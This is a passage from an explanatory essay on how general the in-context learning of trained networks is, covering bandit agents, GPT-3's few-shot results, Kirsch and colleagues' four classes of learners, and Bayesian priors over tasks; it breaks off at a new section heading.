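# How general the learning of trained AI systems is, and what that means for unfamiliar inputs

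## How a network with fixed weights can still learn

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into an output, such as the next word or a steering command. Developers train the network on data until its outputs are good enough, then usually fix its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before putting it to use. A network with fixed weights can still improve at a task while working on it. A language model may translate more reliably after reading a few sample translations, and a game-playing agent can choose better moves once it has seen which moves work. Researchers disagree about whether this ability is limited to recognising tasks from training or extends to tasks that training never contained. How general it is could affect how a system behaves when its inputs no longer resemble its training data.

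### Weights, activations and training

The *weights* of a network are the numbers that multiply the signals passing between its units. GPT-3, the language model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion weights. The *activations* of a network are the numbers its units produce for a particular input, so they change with the input. The weights stay the same unless somebody trains the network further.

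Training makes many small corrections to the network's weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss scores how bad the output was. An algorithm then calculates, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the loss, and shifts it a little in that direction. A language model trains on stretches of text. It predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is low when it gave the actual next token a high probability.

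Deep reinforcement learning trains a network through rewards, without giving it correct answers to copy. The network controls an agent, which observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. "Deep" means only that the network has many layers.

In both cases, the system's training data come from a *training distribution*, which is a range of tasks and inputs with their frequencies. Its breadth affects what the system learns. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that trains in a single maze and learns the way through it, whereas an agent that trains on a broad class of mazes learns a strategy for exploring new ones.

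### Outer and inner learning

The agent trained on many mazes learns in two ways. Over thousands of mazes, training changes its weights, which is *outer learning*. Within one maze, it stops entering dead ends it has already run into, and it can do this even with fixed weights. This is *inner learning*, and the improvement comes from changes in the network's activations and any history available to it.

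Other papers use different names for the same division. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls the two parts an outer loop and an inner loop. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes a "slow" algorithm that tunes the weights and a "fast" one whose state is stored in the activations. The idea is older than both papers. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) cites work from as early as 1990 on networks that learn with constant weights.

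Learning requires more than responding to an input. A chess program that plays different moves in different positions has not learned anything by doing so. Run and Ding (2026) similarly argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a network can learn from a prompt only if the prompt contains evidence it can use to change its later decisions in a way that suits the task. The usual sign of such learning is that performance improves as evidence accumulates.

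### A slot machine with unknown payout rates

The standard illustration is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays out with its own fixed probability, and the player does not know either one. Suppose that developers train an agent on thousands of such machines. For each machine they pick both payout rates at random between 0 and 1, wipe the agent's memory, and allow it 100 pulls. (Wang and colleagues trained agents in just this way.)

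An agent that always pulled the left lever would collect 50 payouts per machine on average, because the left lever is good on some machines and bad on others. An agent that always pulled the better lever would collect about 67, since the higher of two random rates averages two thirds. An agent that isn't told which lever is better can average more than 50 only by basing its choices on earlier results from the same machine. Outer learning therefore favours weights that implement such a strategy. Rewarding payouts over all 100 pulls is enough, and nobody has to program the strategy or reward learning itself.

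Now the developers fix the weights and present a new machine, on which the left lever pays 30 per cent of the time and the right lever 70 per cent. At each step the network receives its last action, the last reward and the number of the pull. It needs the reward in particular: when Wang and colleagues removed that input, their agents fell to chance. An ideal player who knew only that any payout rate was equally likely would estimate each lever's rate as its payouts plus one, divided by its pulls plus two. The first pulls might go like this:

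| Pull | Lever | Result | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | left | nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | right | payout | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | right | payout | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | right | nothing | 1/3 | 3/5 |

One failed pull is weak evidence against the left lever, so with 96 pulls left, a good agent may well try it again to make sure. As results accumulate, its estimates for the two levers diverge and it keeps to the right lever, though its weights haven't changed since before the first pull.

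The activations have changed. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that optimal play on independent levers requires a record of the successes and failures on each. For two levers, the activations must therefore hold four counts. The network can discard the order of the results, which does not matter, but it needs more than each lever's success rate. A lever that has paid once in two pulls and a lever that has paid 50 times in 100 have the same rate, but another pull on the first would teach the agent far more.

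The network can store these counts in any pattern of activations that later layers can use, but sometimes the counts are easy to recognise. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict the tosses of coins with unknown biases, where the ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails. When they plotted the network's memory states, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the one theory predicts for the two counts.

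Learning of this kind can work about as well as a strategy designed for the problem. On machines with five levers and 100 pulls, the network that Duan and colleagues trained collected 78.7 payouts on average. Random pulling collected 49.9, and the Gittins index, a strategy that a mathematician designed for such problems, collected 78.3. The network did worse than the Gittins index in the hardest setting, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, collecting 438.9 payouts against 463.7. In all of these tests, the new machines came from the same distribution as the training machines.

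### Worked examples in a prompt

The examples in a language model's prompt can be evidence about its task, much as the first pulls are evidence about the levers. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a short prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". On its own, "goodbye" could continue in many ways, but the two pairs suggest that the task is to translate English into French. To apply the relation between the English and French words to the new case, the model must represent that relation in its activations.

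Brown and colleagues called this *in-context learning*. They defined it as the inner loop of a process whose outer loop is ordinary training on text, and said it occurs within the forward pass, the single run of the network from input to output. Training on text can favour in-context learning for the same reason that training on many slot machines favours keeping count. A document often repeats a pattern, such as a list of sums or a column of translated phrases, and a network that picks up the pattern from the early lines will predict the later ones better.

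One test in the GPT-3 paper shows how much a few examples can help. Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of common words, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked the model to recover the word. GPT-3 succeeded 8.26 per cent of the time with only an instruction, 45.4 per cent with one worked example, and 67.2 per cent with many. Examples did not help with every task. The model read reversed words correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, however many examples it saw.

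The gain on inserted symbols is certainly inner learning in the sense that the model improved with fixed weights. It is less clear whether the model learned the task from the examples. Brown and colleagues took the near-failure without examples as a sign that it did, since such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in the training text, though they could not rule this out. It is also possible that the model already had the skill and the first example mainly clarified the instruction.

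The person who writes a prompt chooses the evidence the network learns from, whereas the bandit agent must gather its own from the slot machine, using pulls that it could have made on the better lever. An agent may therefore be poor at gathering evidence even if it interprets it well.

Lampinen and colleagues propose a definition of in-context learning that goes well beyond learning from worked examples. They include any sequence in which earlier material helps with later predictions in a non-trivial way, even if it only helps to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. By that definition, nearly all language modelling involves some in-context learning. The definition seems too broad for deciding whether a model can learn a new task, but it suggests where the ability might come from, since ordinary text is full of such dependencies.

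### Carrying a memory forward, or looking back

Networks differ in how they keep hold of the evidence. The bandit agents of 2016 were *recurrent* networks. At each step a recurrent network combines the new input with its memory from the step before, and produces an output and a new memory:

new memory = g(input, old memory)

output = f(input, old memory)

The weights determine g and f, and the memory is a set of activations of fixed size. After the fortieth pull, the network has access only to what g preserved of the forty results, so it cannot recover information that g did not store at the time.

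Most language models, including GPT-3, are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a representation of every token in its visible history, and an operation called attention lets it use any of them when it processes the next token. After forty pulls, it can count the payouts afresh before choosing the forty-first, so it doesn't need to keep a running tally, though it can build up partial results as it reads. It can also use a detail from the beginning of the text whose importance becomes clear only at the end. The length of the visible history is limited. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for between 10 and 100 worked examples.

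A transformer's memory grows with the text and slows down each further token, while recurrent designs usually use a fixed amount of memory and time per token but have limited recall (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, *Key-Value Means*, 2026). *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and Nemotron-H among several current models that alternate recurrent layers with full attention. In Qwen3.5-4B, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), 24 layers keep a fixed-size memory and 8 keep one that grows. The growing memory becomes the larger of the two after about 768 tokens.

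Either way, the improvement lasts only as long as the memory or the visible history. When the developers reset the bandit agent for a new machine, it loses its counts. Some language-model agents get around this by writing notes on their experience and reading them later. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) groups such agents with the recurrent ones because both adapt through what they read, not through lasting changes to their weights.

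### How far from the trained tasks?

The bandit agent's competence depends on what its training machines had in common. If the two payout rates had added up to 100 per cent on every machine, a failure on the left lever would be exactly as informative as a success on the right, and a single running score could replace the four counts. An agent that had learned this shortcut would do very well on machines of that type, but could easily go wrong on one with payout rates of 80 and 90 per cent. If it started with the 80 per cent lever, it would get mostly payouts, estimate the other lever's rate at about 20 per cent, and never try it.

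Early agents of this kind did well only on tasks similar to those in their training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one hypothesis that the network may identify the trained task most similar to the new one, then act as if it faced that task. More recent agents have coped with tasks less similar to their training, and the survey lists why they succeed as an open problem.

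The same uncertainty has applied to language models from the start. Brown and colleagues wrote that their term "in-context learning" was meant to be neutral on whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or recognised patterns from its training. They described a spectrum from handling the same kind of examples as in training, through recognising a known task in a new format, to learning a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's position on this spectrum might vary from task to task. It must have learned to translate during training, they thought, but unscrambling words and using invented words seemed the most likely to be newly learned.

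Some researchers would not call this learning. Sewon Min, in an interview quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, said that if learning means gaining an ability the model did not have before, it has to involve changes to the weights. This is partly a matter of definition. Under either definition, it remains a factual question how far improvement with fixed weights extends beyond the trained tasks. A rising score alone cannot answer it, because examples can raise the score either by teaching the model a task or by merely identifying one it can already do.

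## From memorised tasks to learning to learn

In 2020 Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, proposed a spectrum of how general a system's learning is, running from "just learning the task" to "learning to learn". He called the spectrum very fuzzy, with no clear dividing line. It mattered to him because he expected systems nearer the "learning to learn" end to be less constrained by their training data, which would leave more room for misaligned behaviour.

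### Locating a task

Much of the discussion was about GPT-3. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained in *GPT-3* (2020) that the paper introducing the model gave little attention to whether it learned on the fly. The paper's plot for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was not encouraging, because GPT-3 did better with one example than with none but improved little with more.

nostalgebraist guessed that the researchers at OpenAI had a two-part picture in mind, in which a model must know how to do a task and must also know that this is the task at hand. Training on text would teach GPT-3 how to add, and the sums in its prompt would tell it that it should be adding now. On this picture, examples help the model to "locate the task" among the many it can already do.

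Demski thought GPT-3 was unlikely to be learning arithmetic from its examples, and more likely to be learning "we are doing arithmetic right now". nostalgebraist had been less firm, offering the idea only as an interpretation of what other people believed, and thought arithmetic was a bad way to test it.

If task location is the right account, GPT-3 improves with examples, but only within the limits of what it already knows. A single spectrum doesn't separate whether a system improves with examples from how far that improvement can go.

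### Two axes and four classes

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, keep them apart. They consider a function that takes N labelled examples and a new input x′, and returns a prediction y′:

(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x′ → y′

Such a function is a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as N grows. How much they improve is one axis. The other axis is how well the function performs on inputs, tasks or datasets that were absent from training. A plain yes or no on each axis gives four classes:

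- *Task memorisation*: the network performs trained tasks well at once, gains nothing from examples, and fails on new tasks.
- *Task identification*: the network improves with examples, but only on tasks very similar to the trained ones.
- *Zero-shot generalisation*: the network performs unseen tasks well at once, without examples.
- *Learning to learn*: the network improves with examples on trained tasks and also on significantly different ones. Kirsch and colleagues call this a general-purpose learning algorithm.

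An invented example shows the difference. A network learns to label pictures of cats, dogs and horses with the letters A, B and C. It trains on two codes. In the first, cats are A, dogs are B and horses are C. In the second, every animal moves along by one letter, so cats are B, dogs are C and horses are A. The test adds a third code, in which every animal moves along by two letters from the first code, so cats are C, dogs are A and horses are B.

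Suppose for now that each picture has a number printed in its corner, 0, 1 or 2, for how far the letters have moved. The network can memorise both trained codes as six separate facts (a cat with a 0 is A, a cat with a 1 is B, and so on). None of these facts covers a picture with a 2, and if the network uses either trained code instead, it gets every animal wrong. But if it has learned the rule "move the letter by the number in the corner", it gets the new code right immediately.

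Without the number, the network depends on labelled examples. If it has learned only the two trained codes, it can pick one at random and be right half the time, and one example is enough to identify which code applies. It fails on the new code, however many examples it gets. A network that allows for any pairing of animals and letters starts with a one in three chance of being right. One example gives it the letter for that animal and leaves a one in two chance for each of the other two animals, so its average accuracy rises to two in three. An example of a second animal determines the third animal's letter by elimination.

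| Class | Trained codes: accuracy after 0, 1 and 2 examples | New code: accuracy after 0, 1 and 2 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation (number shown) | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Task identification (no number) | 50%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Zero-shot generalisation (number shown) | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Learning to learn (no number) | 33%, 67%, 100% | 33%, 67%, 100% |

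The network that identifies tasks has fewer possibilities to rule out than the one that has learned to learn, so it needs less evidence and improves faster on the trained codes. Rapid improvement on familiar tasks is therefore not evidence of general learning, and only testing on new tasks can distinguish the two networks. The memorising network and the zero-shot one also look identical until they are tested on a picture with a 2.

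Kirsch and colleagues measured learning as the accuracy of the last prediction in a sequence minus the accuracy of the first. In the table, that difference is zero for both memorisation and zero-shot generalisation, so telling them apart also requires knowing how high the accuracy is.

A reinforcement learning agent can also be a memoriser. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, imagines training a recurrent network on slot machines whose first arm always pays far more on average than the second. The network learns to favour the first arm whatever rewards it receives. This strategy is the best one for those machines but fails completely on others. The same kind of network can learn to compare the arms if the better arm varies across its training machines, so a network's design doesn't determine whether it becomes a memoriser.

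### Why one line is not enough

Task identification and zero-shot generalisation each have a different ability that task memorisation lacks. A network that identifies tasks uses the examples it is given but can only handle tasks it already knows, whereas a zero-shot network can handle new tasks but doesn't use examples. Each can do something the other can't, so any ranking of the two would be arbitrary.

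Demski's spectrum fits three of the four classes reasonably well, running from memorisation through identification to learning to learn. The transformers that Kirsch and colleagues trained changed in this order as the number of training tasks grew. The spectrum has no natural place for the fourth class, zero-shot generalisation, because a network in that class would be near the far end if ranked by the breadth of what it can do, but near the start if ranked by how much it learns from examples.

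The two axes do not give sharp boundaries either, and Kirsch and colleagues speak of the *extent* to which a system learns and generalises. A network might work out from the trained codes that the letters always shift together. Shown one cat labelled C, it then gets all of a new code right without having trained on it. But it fails on a code in which cats are A, dogs are C and horses are B, because two letters have swapped places. It therefore counts as having learned to learn only if the test is limited to codes in which the letters shift together.

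So a claim that a system is a general learner is incomplete until we know which tasks the system faced. The definitions depend heavily on the terms "very similar" and "significantly different", and Kirsch and colleagues do not quantify either. Their own standard was fairly demanding, since they wanted learning that carried over between entirely different datasets, such as from pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of clothing.

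### Any context that helps

The broad definition of in-context learning that Lampinen and colleagues propose can be stated exactly. A sequence task presents observations o₁, o₂ and so on, and requires a prediction or an action at each step. Write L for the loss, π* for the best possible policy given what it can see, and E for the average over a distribution D of sequences. The task is non-trivial if

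E_D[L(π*(o₁, …, o_t))] < E_D[L(π*(o_t, t))]

In words, the condition is that the best policy that sees the whole history has a lower average loss than the best policy that sees only the current observation and the step number. Including the step number excludes tasks that need a clock but no other information from the past, such as producing the same list every time. Lampinen and colleagues propose that any distribution meeting this condition will produce some kind of in-context learning.

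Memory helps an agent play a slot machine with unknown payout rates, because the results of earlier pulls help it choose later ones. Memory doesn't help with the machines that Kirsch imagines, at least if the first arm is always better, because a policy with no memory can keep pulling that arm.

The inequality is a condition on the task and the best possible policies for it, so it does not show what any particular network has learned. Lampinen and colleagues accept this and warn that networks may rely on shortcuts or memorise where they can, and that training on a non-trivial task does not guarantee learning that generalises.

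The definition also groups cases differently from the four classes. If a language model follows the instruction "Translate English to French" without seeing any translations, Kirsch and colleagues' scheme would class this as zero-shot generalisation if the task was new. Lampinen and colleagues would call it in-context learning, because the instruction is earlier text that lowers the loss on what follows. They add that a description of the task sometimes works nearly as well as a set of examples. The two groups disagree about whether evidence has to come as examples, not about what the model does.

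One could object that a term this broad becomes empty. Lampinen and colleagues reply that most readers will agree a model has learned something if it reads a new definition and then uses it to answer questions. They think it is a small step from there to working out which unfamiliar character a pronoun refers to. In both cases the model takes in a fact it could not have known and uses it later. This seems right, but it does not settle how general the learning is.

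Generalisation can be divided into three partly separate abilities: learning something new, learning it from different kinds of presentation, and applying it flexibly. For instance, a model might infer a function from examples with whole numbers but fail to apply it to fractions or state it as a rule. Testing it on more whole numbers would not reveal this limit on its generality.

### A Pong agent and a repeated vector

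One commenter on Demski's proposal objected that a bandit agent that bases its choices on earlier payouts is nothing special, since an agent playing the video game Pong also looks at where the ball is before it moves its paddle. Demski agreed that the Pong agent was very far towards "just learning the task", but thought that other systems were closer to learning to learn.

Both agents respond to what they observe, but they differ in how long an observation stays useful. The ball's position matters only for a moment, and knowing it does not make the Pong agent better at the next rally. Each pull of a lever narrows the bandit agent's estimate of a payout rate that stays the same for the rest of the session. For Kirsch, learning requires something unknown or changing in the environment that calls for adaptation, and an ordinary game of Pong has very little of that for a trained agent. It would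 have more if the paddle's speed varied from game to game. An agent that tested the paddle early on and played better afterwards would be learning in the same sense as the bandit agent.

Lampinen and colleagues' condition gives an odd result for Pong. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so an agent that remembers the previous frame can do better than one that doesn't, and Pong counts as a non-trivial sequence task. If the developers include the last few frames in each observation, as they often do for video games, the advantage of memory largely disappears and so does the in-context learning, though the agent may play exactly as before. Lampinen and colleagues concede that their boundaries between observations are somewhat arbitrary. For Pong, at least, it seems better to ask whether play improves over the course of the game.

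Their own simplest example is a network that receives a vector (a list of numbers) and must output it again after a delay. A network trained on this task can store and reproduce vectors it never saw in training. They count this as a minimal kind of generalisable in-context learning, in which the network learns a new input pattern, though they admit that the task seems almost too simple to count as learning.

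Which of the four classes the network belongs to depends on what we call a task. If the task is "repeat the vector", the network was trained on it and simply performs it on new inputs. If each vector sets its own task, such as "output 4, 0, 7, 7, 2", the network has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the five digits of an unseen task, but gets them all right after one example. The learning curve could hardly be steeper, yet the network has only a procedure for copying. It would presumably fail if the examples showed vectors coming out in reverse order.

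Invented words raise the same problem. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". GPT-3 wrote five such sentences, each for a different word, and all were at least plausible. nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the paper's results and wondered why the researchers had not tried a larger sample. The words were new, but ordinary text contains many examples of a word being used after it is defined. The results are therefore encouraging evidence that GPT-3 could apply a familiar procedure to new content, but little evidence about whether it could learn new procedures.

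### Sums and parodies

GPT-3's arithmetic is harder to classify, because its accuracy was well above zero without any examples and still rose when the prompt included some. The few-shot column below shows its accuracy with 50 worked sums in the prompt, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Addition of numbers with up to | No example | One example | Few-shot | Share of the gain due to the first example |
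|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 98% |
| 3 digits | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 68% |
| 4 digits | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 47% |
| 5 digits | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 33% |

GPT-3 had not simply stored the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and the model often made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one. It could still have memorised the task, since a network can do that by learning a fixed skill for it, without storing answers.

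nostalgebraist saw two possible explanations, and thought that both might be partly true. GPT-3 might have picked up ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. In that case it already takes the plus sign to mean addition, and examples should hardly matter. Or it might have a general ability to work out arbitrary formal systems, with the examples showing what each symbol means. nostalgebraist thought this would be a remarkable thing to find in a language model and doubted that it was happening. Either way the 50 examples were puzzling. What could the fiftieth sum rule out that the first 49 had left open?

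The two-digit results fit task identification well. One example produces nearly all of the gain, although at 99.6 per cent there was almost no room left to improve. The results for longer sums fit less well. If the examples only identified the task as addition, one should work about as well as 50 whatever the length of the numbers, but with five digits two thirds of the gain comes after the first example. A run of correct answers may also make it more likely that the text comes from a careful source, which matters more for sums that people often get wrong, or the extra examples may help the model apply its method more reliably. Neither possibility requires the model to learn addition from the prompt. It got 77 per cent of two-digit sums right with no examples, so it had clearly learned a good deal about addition already.

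A better test would use what nostalgebraist called "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else. For example, it could mean "add the numbers, then add one", so that 2 + 2 is 5 and 3 + 4 is 8. Ordinary addition would then always give the wrong answer, so a model that improved with examples would have to be learning more from them than which familiar task to do. Even then, it could be combining skills it already had, since adding one is a familiar operation. The arithmetic tests in the GPT-3 paper all used the symbols with their usual meanings.

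Literary parodies consist almost entirely of such combinations. Lit Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* reported on the parodies, puns and poems that Gwern Branwen, an enthusiast for the technology, had produced with GPT-3. Branwen thought the model could "meta-learn" many textual tasks from examples or instructions alone. Demski gave Harry Potter parodies as an example where the distinction between locating a task and learning one becomes very blurred.

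Suppose a prompt contains a parody of Harry Potter in the style of Hemingway, then asks for one in the style of Jane Austen. The model may never have seen an Austen parody of Harry Potter, in which case writing a good one after a single demonstration would be something new. But its training data includes a lot about Harry Potter, a lot of Austen, and many parodies of other things. A model that has learned 100 books and 100 styles can combine them in 10,000 ways, most of which it has never seen, and the demonstration may do little more than indicate which kind of combination to produce. Removing the demonstration would partly test this. If the model wrote an equally good parody from the request alone, that would be zero-shot generalisation, and the model would not have needed to learn anything from the example.

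Demski made a stricter comparison, pointing out that GPT-3, with its weights fixed, could not relearn the task in an alien language. It would have to learn the characters, the author's habits and the language itself from the prompt, and one example would not be nearly enough.

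## Does a general learner differ from a very good conditional model?

Demski leaned towards distinguishing systems that acquire a general-purpose learning algorithm from those that "merely" become very good *conditional models*, which predict what comes next given what came before. A conditional model tracks many local regularities as they shift in its data, whereas a general learning algorithm can exploit a much wider range of regularities. Demski was unsure where to place GPT-3. He also had no idea whether the reinforcement learning agents that had prompted the discussion were learners in this sense or had only modelled their tasks well.

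### Forecasting the weather

His own example shows how hard it is to distinguish a general learner from a very good conditional model. Suppose a network is trained to forecast the weather in a world that is usually sunny, but where rain always lasts exactly two days. The network learns to forecast a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call that learning from examples.

If rain lasts longer, so that one wet day makes another more likely, a single rainy day improves the network's forecasts for the days that follow. This already looks a little like learning from one example. If each further day of rain in a row makes rain the next day even more likely, the forecasts keep improving with every example, even though the weights are fixed.

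In the final case, the rules themselves drift. Sun and rain alternate for a while, then long wet spells become more likely to end, and then the weather repeats a pattern of two wet days and a dry one. To forecast well, the network has to work out the current rule from recent weather. Demski thought that its model would resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm, although it was still only a very good model of the weather. He added that at some level of sophistication, learning a general way to adapt may be easier than learning all the specific things the network has to adapt to.

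Only the last version requires the network to infer something it wasn't given. In the earlier versions, one rule holds throughout. This difference is a reason to draw the line just before the last version, but we can't always tell from a predictor's forecasts which of these situations it is in, as a classic urn puzzle shows.

An urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned along with a new ball of the same colour. This rule never changes, and each white ball drawn makes white more likely on the next draw. After w white balls in n draws, the chance of white is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Now suppose a coin has a hidden heads rate, picked at random between 0 and 1. Each flip gives evidence about that rate, and after h heads in n flips the best prediction for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula that applied to each lever of the slot machine.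 If we match white with heads, any given sequence is as probable from the urn as from the coin. A network that predicts one perfectly therefore also predicts the other perfectly, and we can't tell from its forecasts alone whether it is following a fixed rule or learning a hidden rate.

### Warm water, hot water and ice

A commenter who replied to Demski saw only a difference of degree between the two kinds of system, like the difference between warm and hot water.

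The commenter first asked whether human reasoning counts as a general-purpose learning algorithm. They had heard, but not checked, that neural networks can overtake human understanding of subjects such as DNA and materials science while using far less computation. If so, human reasoning may be the more specialised of the two. We could then call it a very good conditional model and reserve the word "general" for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The commenter thought that sharp changes appear only when we measure systems against a fixed reference point, such as human performance.

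The two positions are closer than the image suggests. Demski also called the range very fuzzy, and the commenter accepted that hot water is hotter than warm water. They agree that systems differ in how wide a range of regularities they can pick up from a history, and that there are intermediate cases. They disagree about whether there is also a change in kind at some point. Such a change could still have intermediate cases, as freezing water contains both ice and liquid, but Demski gives no example of where it would come.

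A conditional model is any procedure that reads a history and predicts what comes next, so even the most general learning algorithm is one. It therefore makes more sense to ask which histories a system predicts well and how it arrives at its predictions. Bayesian statistics offers a fairly precise answer to the first question.

### An average over tasks

Ortega and colleagues work out what a network should learn from training on many tasks. A task θ is drawn with probability P(θ) and generates a training sequence. The network receives the sequence but isn't told which task produced it. Its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next.

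Suppose a network trains on a million sequences of coin flips, half from coins that land heads 20 per cent of the time and half from coins that land heads 80 per cent of the time. About 223 of the sequences will begin with a given order of six heads and four tails, 210 from the 80 per cent coins and 13 from the 20 per cent coins. The next flip is heads in roughly 170 of these, or 76.5 per cent, so the network minimises its loss by predicting heads with probability 0.765 after this history. It doesn't need an explicit representation of the two kinds of coin to do this.

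The general formula is

P(next | history) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) × P(next | θ, history)

where P(θ | history) is proportional to P(θ) × P(history | θ).

The ideal prediction is an average of the predictions that suit each task, weighted by how common the task was in training (its *prior weight*) multiplied by how well it fits the history so far. For the coins, each head not offset by a tail multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin by four. Six heads and four tails leave two such heads, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the prediction is (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/17, which is again 0.765.

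Calculating such an average directly is often impractical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the network's alternative as "amortized" inference, in which the network learns the calculation once, during training, and reuses it on each new history. This makes the network efficient on familiar families of tasks, but it also relies on the assumptions of the mixture it trained on.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) traces the same idea for language models to Xie and colleagues. Here the hidden task is whatever generated the prompt, and worked examples are evidence about it. In Tong and colleagues' version, the ideal predictor's error falls exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the competing task that is hardest to tell apart from the right one.

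On this account, task identification and learning to learn both consist of using the examples to update a prior over tasks. We call it identification when only a few tasks have prior weight, because the examples soon single one out, but the same updating looks like learning something new when the weight is spread over a rich range of tasks. How general a predictor is depends on which tasks have prior weight, and how much.

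### A coin that training left out

Two ideal predictors show how much this matters. Model A was trained only on coins with heads rates of 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. Model B was trained on coins with heads rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both then predict flips of a new coin with a heads rate of 0.6, followed by one with a rate of 0.8.

| Coin and flips so far | Model A's prediction for heads | Model B's prediction for heads |
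|---|---|---|
| New 0.6 coin, 6 heads in 10 | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| New 0.6 coin, 60 heads in 100 | 0.800 | 0.598 |
| Trained 0.8 coin, 8 heads in 10 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

On the new coin, model A's predictions get worse with more evidence. Its prior gives no weight to a rate of 0.6, so it can only shift weight between 0.2 and 0.8, and it moves toward 0.8 because that is the closer fit. Its excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows the coin's true rate, ends up at 0.105 nats per flip (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Predicting 0.5 every time would give an excess loss of only 0.020 nats per flip. Model A is still updating exactly as the formula requires, but the formula guarantees that predictions will approach the truth only if the truth is among the tasks with prior weight, an assumption that Ortega and colleagues make explicit.

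Model A does better on the coin used in training because it has fewer possibilities to rule out, as did the network that had learned only two letter codes.

### What breadth costs

Gwern Branwen argued similarly in the same discussion that a narrow algorithm can be more efficient than a general one. Dactyl, OpenAI's robot-hand system, used a general reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train a recurrent network. The trained network could adapt to many possible robot hands from very little experience. Branwen guessed that it did so several orders of magnitude faster than PPO could have trained a network for each hand directly. The network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, which has little in common with Dactyl's task of rotating cubes, but PPO would still work.

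This also helps explain why training would produce an inner learner. Demski had found it a bit absurd that an algorithm for learning from rewards would build a second one inside the network. If Branwen is right, the second is useful because it is more specialised than the first.

For coins, we can calculate the tradeoff exactly. The table gives the total expected excess loss over the first 100 flips, again compared with a predictor that knows the true rate.

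| Predictor | 0.8 coin | 0.6 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 nats | 11.0 nats |
| Model B | 1.8 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Always 0.5 | 19.3 nats | 2.0 nats |

Model B's breadth costs it about one nat on the trained coin and saves it more than nine on the new one. It is a cheap form of insurance, and there is a general reason for this. Ortega and colleagues give a bound that implies that the total excess loss on a task, however long the sequence, can't exceed −log P(θ). A task with half the prior weight costs at most 0.7 nats, and a task with a millionth of it costs at most 13.8. (No single rate has a positive share of model B's prior, so its loss has no such ceiling, but it grows only very slowly with the number of flips.)

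A predictor can also combine the two. Suppose model C gives 90 per cent of its prior weight to model A's two coins and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over all rates. On a 0.8 coin, its total log loss is at most about 0.1 nats higher than model A's. On the 0.6 coin, it predicts 0.733 after 6 heads in 10, which is close to model A's answer, but 0.598 after 60 heads in 100, the same as model B. Somebody testing model C would probably conclude after ten flips that it only identifies trained coins, but after a hundred that it can learn new ones.

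Model C makes it hard to draw a sharp boundary. A prior weight of exactly zero does seem to differ sharply from a positive one, because no amount of evidence can raise it, but in practice a very small weight can be just as limiting. If model A gave the 0.6 coin a weight of one in a trillion, it would need roughly 260 flips before it favoured 0.6 over 0.8. With a weight of one in 10¹⁰⁰, it would need about 2,200. In a test of 100 flips, both versions would look just like the original model A. Evidence about a language task can accumulate much faster, since one worked translation provides far more information than one flip, but a prompt is still finite.

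Whether a zero weight rules out success depends on what we count as one task. Tong and colleagues consider long assignments that never appeared in training as a whole but break down into steps that did, such as extracting a field, transforming a record and checking the result. The ideal predictor gives the whole assignment zero weight and so cannot select it, but an agent may complete it by carrying out the familiar steps one after another. The errors of the steps add up, and one step with little support in training can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues take the plan as given, so their analysis doesn't show whether the agent could have found it.

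### Every computable sequence

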